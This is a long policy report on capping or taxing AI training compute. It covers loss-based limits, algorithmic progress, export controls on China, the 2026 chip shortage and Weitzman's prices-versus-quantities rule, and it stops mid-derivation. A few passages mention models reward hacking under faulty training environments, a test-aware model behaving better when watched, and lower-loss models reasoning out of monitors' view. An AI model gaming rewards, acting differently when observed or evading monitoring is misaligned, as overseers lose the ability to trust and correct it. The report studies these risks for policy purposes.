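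A token is a word or part of one. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, is the same measure on a different scale.

Unlike many AI benchmarks, loss does not quickly reach a maximum score. It also reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and might give warning of some that nobody has thought to test. 机器之心 reports that, on OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.732. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. Another drop as large as the one between those two models would bring OpenAI almost to that range, so a limit there could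 take effect soon.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make the models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily solve this by testing every company's models on a shared dataset. They worry more about manipulation. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

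Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss figures in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss misses whatever a model learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests:

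| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in OpenAI's pre-training results between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit on loss could therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in those years.

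Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily raise a model's measured pre-training loss without weakening the finished product. For instance, they could change how quickly the model learns near the end of pre-training, or train it partly on a different objective. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pre-training loss. To get a worse score for overall capability, a company would have to sell a worse model or cheat on the tests, and auditors would be more likely to catch that cheating.

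He also fears that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put smaller base models through heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has linked some recent incidents to faulty ones. In its automated audits of four models that went through reinforcement learning together, misaligned behaviour decreased as base model size increased, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

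That evidence is thin, as Kaplan concedes. It comes from four models made by one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Models with lower loss also carry a risk. OpenAI has found that they can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives human or automated monitors less to read. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve as well, and thinks restricting pre-training alone would be the greater danger.

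Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. He connects this with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait some days before using a new model in their own capabilities research. On 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

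Larsen, Lifland and Westover agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete, and think further reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the idea because companies could start with an imperfect standard and extend it. However, a limit on loss or capability would do little to make compute scarce, because a developer could obey it and still buy as many chips as before, to serve customers or look for cheaper ways of reaching the same level.

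### Enforcement

To enforce limits on hardware and training runs, governments would use a register to track each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors, cameras and devices on or beside the chips would check how their owners use them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for chips that officials know about, and that finding hidden ones would be the hardest part. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide it, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips would therefore depend mainly on sales records, tip-offs and the register. Limits on research shares or capability need auditors inside the companies, with access to their computing records and unreleased models. American companies have accepted a weaker form of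 outside checking, including independent audits, in a voluntary accord with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

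## How long would a limit last as training methods improve?

Even a cap that nobody breaks would lose some of its force each year, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The term covers better model designs and training procedures and, in most estimates, better data. The usual measure is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. If that rate is constant, the time until a legal run can match a larger run of today is:

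time = log(size of the larger run ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most Claude models of 2026 used, is 100 times that cap. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a legal run could match the larger run's capabilities after about 4.2 years. At tenfold a year it would take two years, and at sixtyfold about 1.1.

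The delay would be longer measured against a world without a cap, where the frontier would have kept advancing. Suppose developers would otherwise have made their largest runs four times bigger each year. A model due in two years would then use 16 times as much compute as today's, and under the cap better methods would have to make up for this factor of 16 as well as the factor of 100. The delay to that model is log(100 × 16) ÷ log(yearly factor).

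| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^24 run to match a 10^26 run of today | Delay to a model otherwise due in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

The fourfold growth is only an illustration. Both columns also depend on the assumption that research continues at the same pace under the cap, which may be wrong.

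Better training methods would undermine the hardware rule just as quickly. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take almost five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Once methods are a hundred times more efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 days.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The range of 3 to 60 comes from Barnett, who collected earlier estimates in *The Closing Window*. Several sources fall near the bottom of that range, including three that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists together. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed a factor of about 4. A study based on the prices of open models found a factor of about 3 after removing the effect of cheaper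 hardware.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure with far more uncertainty. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

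The main difficulty is estimating k, which Ho and colleagues had enough data to do for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 estimate implies that the compute needed falls fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 estimate implies twentyfold. If extra compute helps less, better methods have to explain more of the observed progress. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

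Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly interact, so they multiply to about 44 over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. An estimate that ignored data would miss most of that. An estimate based on benchmarks may include gains that came from reinforcement learning, or from developers tuning their models to the tests, rather than from pre-training.

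Some training methods help far more at large scale (Davidson, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026), so a strict cap would probably lose its effect more slowly than estimates from frontier models suggest. Patel and Han's low figure is consistent with this, though their runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than the strictest proposed cap, and they think data quality may matter less for large models.

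The limit could also erode faster than Ho and colleagues estimate, because they excluded distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's output. Under a cap, developers could still distil existing strong models unless the law stopped them. Leaving aside Patel and Han's small runs, the central estimates here lie between about 3 and 9. At those rates, a cap of 10^24 would allow what 10^26 does today after roughly two to four years. A rate of 60 is hard to rule out, but it looks more like a bad case to plan for than a best guess.

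### Could developers still find better methods?

A cap might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much they need. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors had adopted. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and noted the capacity of the researchers' hardware.

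Many of the experiments were small. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat that computation in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

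Barnett then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible under various caps. Limiting total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half, and so would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many chips without monitoring, so on this evidence at least half of these discoveries could have been made on unmonitored hardware.

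However, the share of improvements is only a rough guide to the share of progress, because some improvements are worth much more than others. The transformer could have been invented under a strict compute cap, but most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues credit to it appear only in large training runs. Barnett suggests that future work should relate the compute used for each discovery to its value.

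His figures also leave out a good deal:

- Published papers describe what worked. Failed experiments and early exploration may have used much more compute.
- He counted the first paper on each idea, and only some of those papers tested the idea at large scale.
- Secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are missing, and so is all work on reinforcement learning.

These gaps would make a cap look weaker than it is if the missing work needed a lot of compute. But the researchers had no particular reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier or run their chips for longer, and they would probably look harder for methods that need less compute.

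The compute used to develop a new method is also rising. Excluding improvements that used negligible compute, the FLOP required grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better equipment. If both trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research, even though they are only a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier models used in 2025.

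Scher and colleagues' cap happens to be the same number, but it applies to a single run, whereas Barnett's figure is the total for all the experiments in a paper. A research team could use 10^24 FLOP across fifty smaller runs without breaking the cap. To slow the search for better methods, a government would need to set a low limit on research compute or hardware. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he expects export controls on chips to have little effect on rival countries' methods.

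### Signs that progress has sped up

All of this evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published two analyses in November 2026 that suggest the pace has changed.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The figure drops to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI's contribution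 to the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly factor. If better methods were behind the whole change, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the 10^24 cap in the earlier example would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. That is probably too pessimistic, because the index also reflects larger runs and more reinforcement learning. Still, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks greater efficiency, as opposed to more compute, accounts for a very large part of the acceleration.

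If AI is doing the research, it matters a lot whether a cap covers only training runs or research compute as well. If it covers only training runs, developers could still use every chip they own to run existing models that work on better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further. But METR was studying a company whose compute was growing very fast, so the finding is weak evidence about a company whose compute was frozen by law. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

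Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. In a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models account for most of this change. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same amount. Each company may therefore have had one boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. If so, a cap would lose its effect faster than older estimates imply, but the pace need not keep increasing.

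METR's other analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), uses the loss figures that OpenAI published in November and fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast, so a year's progress at the old rate now takes about seven weeks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text for the test.

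In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that several delayed improvements at OpenAI arrived together. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pre-training. Its co-founder Greg Brockman then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had saved up, and used its idle capacity for a quick series of larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not insist that it is right.

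A cap would have prevented whatever part of the drop in loss came from larger runs, but not the part that came from better methods, which needed no extra compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed without knowing how many FLOP went into each model. If gw is right, though, OpenAI has also shown on a small scale what could happen when a limit ends.

### What happens when a limit ends

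While a limit holds, chips, money and untried ideas can pile up. They make possible a jump in capability, called an overhang, that could come soon after a government lifts the limit or someone breaks it.

The size of the overhang depends on the kind of limit. Suppose again that developers would otherwise have quadrupled the compute in their largest runs each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A complete pause on frontier training would keep both gains out of finished models, so the overhang would be a factor of √(4 × 3), or about 3.5, after six months and 144 after two years. Under a fixed cap, developers would keep using better methods in the runs they are allowed, so the overhang after two years would be only the 16-fold growth in compute, plus any methods that need larger runs to work. Capability would rise throughout the cap,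 and the jump at the end would be smaller.

This helps explain why Calero prefers a slowly rising cap to an early pause. If the largest run doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a normal year's progress would take about 17 months at the same assumed rates. Spare chips would still accumulate under such a cap, so removing it suddenly could also cause a jump.

An overhang makes a limit worse than no limit only in fairly unusual circumstances. Chips or methods must keep improving while the limit is in force, the limit must end abruptly, and developers must be able to use their savings at once. Outside estimates cited by gw put a large training run at three or four months, and OpenAI's two years of trouble suggest that scaling up can be harder than buying chips. Even a very fast recovery would normally only return development to where it would have been without the limit. The dangerous model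 would then arrive no earlier, but regulators and safety researchers would have less time with each of the models leading up to it.

A limit could stop working sooner if it led developers to better training methods. Anthropic has raised this possibility about limits on pre-training. According to Lorica's description of the argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), companies could spend the time looking for better ways to train. They already do this, so the worry is only about any extra effort a limit would cause.

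A limit would also reduce demand for chips, which partly answers fears of an overhang. Chip makers pay for new designs and factories out of expected sales. If developers couldn't use more chips for training, they would order fewer, and chips would improve more slowly. How much more slowly depends on what else people want chips for. Final training runs accounted for only around 7% of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024, so a cap on those alone would leave most of its demand in place. Companies would keep buying chips for experiments and inference, and could later use many of them for a big training run. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar would also buy four times as much computing after five years. A cap on research compute or a data-centre moratorium would cut demand much more. That would leave a smaller overhang, but the limit would cost more while it lasted.

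Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some computing capacity unmonitored. A country that then abandoned the agreement would have a head start.

### Restricting the research itself

A government could lower the cap every year as methods improve, but this soon becomes impractical. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to block the same models, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 10^19, which takes one H100 about seven hours. Methods for training one model across many separate sites would make enforcement even harder, because no single site would need to be large.

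Barnett describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks compute-based rules would probably be infeasible by then. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once people know it, so he expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need limits on research as well. These would cover work that makes AI more capable in general and work on training across many sites, while leaving as much other research alone as possible.

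Enforcement would mean tracking the people who do such work and interviewing them regularly. Barnett points out that only a fairly small number of researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may also be unwilling to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors, and even a state with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none.

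It would be hard to decide which research to ban. A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's 2025 study were more efficient ways of doing the same calculations, which can also make existing AI cheaper to run. Much of the progress that Patel and Han measured came from cleaning and selecting text, which is ordinary data engineering. A broad ban would block useful work of both kinds, while a narrow one would let much algorithmic progress continue. Scientists would also lose some freedom to study and publish. Barnett accepts that restricting research would delay AI's benefits along with its risks, and thinks it is "likely worth trading some speed" for safer development.

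*The Closing Window* recommends that governments start with cheaper preparations, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report progress in automating their research, rather than impose such restrictions now. The reporting may be more urgent than the tracking. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, officials would learn less and less about where new methods come from by interviewing human researchers, and would have to watch what developers do with the models they already have.

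## What has happened where compute was already scarce or costly?

No government has yet capped or taxed frontier training, but developers have had to work with scarce or expensive compute in two settings. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 a worldwide shortage of chips and memory raised the price of compute for everyone.

### US export controls on China

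When the controls began in October 2022, Nvidia responded with the H800, a degraded H100 that complied with them, as Allen explained in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. About a million Nvidia chips still reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s (another weakened design), according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

US policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. The Trump administration tightened the rules on the H20 in April 2025, but in December President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip. The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the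 computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that in early November 2026 US law still didn't restrict cloud companies from selling them compute. Since 19 November, a new rule has required suppliers to have a US licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies a significant amount of compute.

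Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule counts linked data centres together. Anyone already serving Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to look for the rule's effects in finished models.

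### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, while the strongest American ones are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days between the first closed model reaching the same score on a combined index of benchmarks and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

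Government tests have found longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so the longer figures are probably more accurate.

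*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that scored similarly to Z.ai's previous model, and the lags below are based on their release dates.

| Chinese model | Kind of test | Lag | Source |
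|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Broad | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.2 | Broad | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad | about 8 months | CAISI |

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the best American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

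It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. On cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that the leaders have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute they have.

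### Why the gap is hard to interpret

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, so judging the companies' results against it alone would make compute seem much less important than supporters of limits believe. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Customs records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

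Rented chips add to the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's compute that include smuggled hardware and Western cloud services. Adding up the chips gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and adding up the work they do gives 2.8 million. This is still very little for a whole country, since OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

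The foreign chips seem to matter most for training. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training.

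*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Distillation makes up for a shortage of chips because the American company's hardware generates the training data. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that other Chinese developers can then distil the first developer's model. In a statement translated by CSET, China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too.

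Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. An analyst quoted by DW thinks the chip controls forced them to be "more creative and efficient". Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. The best-known example, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training bill, is weaker evidence than it looks. Allen points out that the figure covered only one successful pre-training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Any company would like to train more cheaply even without the controls, so it is hard to know how much of this efficiency they caused.

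A comparison with Amazon, which can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, makes it even harder to attribute the lag to the controls. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies evidently also fall behind for other reasons, such as a late start or different priorities.

The most direct evidence that compute is holding Chinese developers back comes from their own plans. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still arrived two months behind the frontier, a one-year interval would raise the average lag over a release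 cycle from five months to eight, because the average is the lag at release plus half the interval. However, Moonshot may not lose all its overseas compute. Z.ai has also missed its November target for GLM-5.5, but one source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, so scarce compute may not fully explain the delay.

### What followers can show about slowing the leaders

A compute limit would probably slow OpenAI or Anthropic more than the Chinese case suggests. A follower knows a result is possible before trying to reproduce it, and can distil the leader's model. A company at the frontier has no such model to learn from and must pay for the failed experiments itself. Limiting the leaders would also slow followers, because they would have weaker models to learn from.

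On the other hand, the leading companies might adapt to a limit better than Moonshot has, because they have more money and unpublished methods, and their AI systems already do part of the research. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be today with unrestricted access to chips. They might have caught up or taken the lead, in which case the controls have achieved a lot even though the gap looks small.

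The lag is also measured in months, and the amount of progress made in a month varies. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a three-month lag covers as much progress as six months did at the old pace. If the lag stays constant while the frontier accelerates, the followers are accelerating too.

The case is fairly good evidence that a country with far less compute than the leaders can reproduce most of their results within a year. This matters for limits that apply only in the United States, and for the claim that they would push development abroad. It is much weaker evidence about a limit that covers every country, because nobody could then legally build the stronger model that followers now copy.

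### How developers responded to the 2026 shortage

The 2026 shortage made phones and PCs more expensive, and it affected the leaders too. Chip rental prices rose 30% early in the year, and more expensive memory raised the cost of new chips. At the end of October, renting one Nvidia B300, a much faster successor to the H100, cost $7.72 an hour.

Developers kept buying compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, well above Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $6.8 billion for all of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if Anthropic had paid 30% more for every chip-hour, a fourfold rise in spending would have bought about three times as much compute (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1).

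The companies that build the data centres behaved the same way. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned 77% more capital spending in 2026 than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth may not be able to speed up much, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. If so, frontier developers could increase their computing power faster than the total supply grows only by taking chips from other users.

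The higher prices hurt Anthropic's profits. Its third-quarter filing shows revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A 30% tax on its whole compute bill would have cost another $3 billion that quarter. A 100% tax would have raised the operating loss to about $10.5 billion if it had bought the same amount of compute. Investors might cover losses that large for a while, but the company would have strong reasons to charge customers more or run fewer experiments.

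### How high a tax would have to be

Prices rose in 2026 because developers wanted more compute, whereas a tax would raise them without any increase in demand. Purchases might have grown even faster at the old price, so their growth doesn't show that developers ignore prices. The shortage does show how quickly demand is growing, and a tax would have to offset that growth before it reduced anyone's compute.

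How much tax this takes depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, the required price is:

new price ÷ old price = (growth to be cancelled)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Suppose a developer would triple its compute each year if the price stayed constant. The table shows the tax that would halve its compute at the end of the first year, from 3 to 1.5 times the starting amount, and the tax that would prevent any growth.

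| Elasticity | Tax to halve compute after one year | Tax to prevent growth for one year | Tax to prevent growth for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300% | 800% | 8,000% |
| 1 | 100% | 200% | 800% |
| 2 | 41% | 73% | 200% |

The 2026 figures can't show which row is right. But the tax rate needed to prevent compute growth rises steeply in every row, so developers would soon pass their earlier level of compute if a government set a tax and never changed it. A tax of around 30%, similar to the price rise in early 2026, would be too small to hold compute steady for even one year in any row.

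These rates are what developers would have to pay on top of the old price, but in a shortage sellers might absorb part of the tax. If competition among buyers has raised the price of a chip-hour from $2 to $2.60, a worldwide tax of 60 cents could leave developers still paying $2.60 and using as many chips as before, while cloud companies received $2 again. The November export rule may already have had a similar effect on prices. While Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, the hourly price of a B300 fell by 7% to $7.19, according to The Business Times. Other things may have contributed, but prices would be expected to fall when a rule removes some buyers and the same chips are still available.

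## Is a cap or a tax the better way to raise the cost?

Developers' demand for compute is growing so fast that a tax would have to rise steeply every year to hold their use steady. A cap would fix the amount directly. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for pollution. They found that the better option depends on how quickly the harm grows and how well the regulator can predict the cost of preventing it.

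### Charging for harm

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to other people. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920, with industrial smoke as one of his examples. A factory pays for its coal but not for its neighbours' dirty air, so it has no financial reason to make less smoke. If it has to pay for the damage from each extra unit of smoke, it will cut back wherever doing so costs less than paying.

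The right tax on an activity can be lower than the damage it does today. In 1971 Baumol and Oates described a factory that causes 50 cents of damage with each unit it makes, but would cause only 20 cents after fitting smoke controls and making other sensible changes. The correct tax is 20 cents per unit, and a tax of 50 cents would reduce output too far.

For AI, even today's damage is hard to estimate. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but consider its probability and size inherently speculative. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 million, and a tax equal to that would add about 70% to the $139 million cost of the run. If the chance is one in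 ten thousand, the tax should be $10 billion, and hardly anyone would train at that size. Nobody can currently say which probability is closer to the truth.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk of a catastrophe gives companies no reason to delay deployment, even though it would hurt them too. Each company would suffer the catastrophe whoever deployed first, so the risk cancels out when it decides when to deploy, however large the risk is. A tax on training wouldn't cancel out in the same way, because only the company doing the training pays it.

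### Weitzman's rule

A regulator that knew every cost and every harm could get the same result from a tax or from a cap divided into tradable permits. The two differ when the regulator is unsure what restraint will cost. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which works better in that case.

Let q be the amount of compute that developers forgo, B(q) the harm this avoids, and C(q) the cost of restraint, meaning the value of the products and research they give up. Each further unit forgone avoids less harm than the one before and costs more. B'' measures how fast the benefit of a further unit changes, so it is negative. C'' measures how fast the cost of a further unit rises, so it is positive. The regulator's estimate of that cost may be wrong, and s² is the variance of the error. Then:

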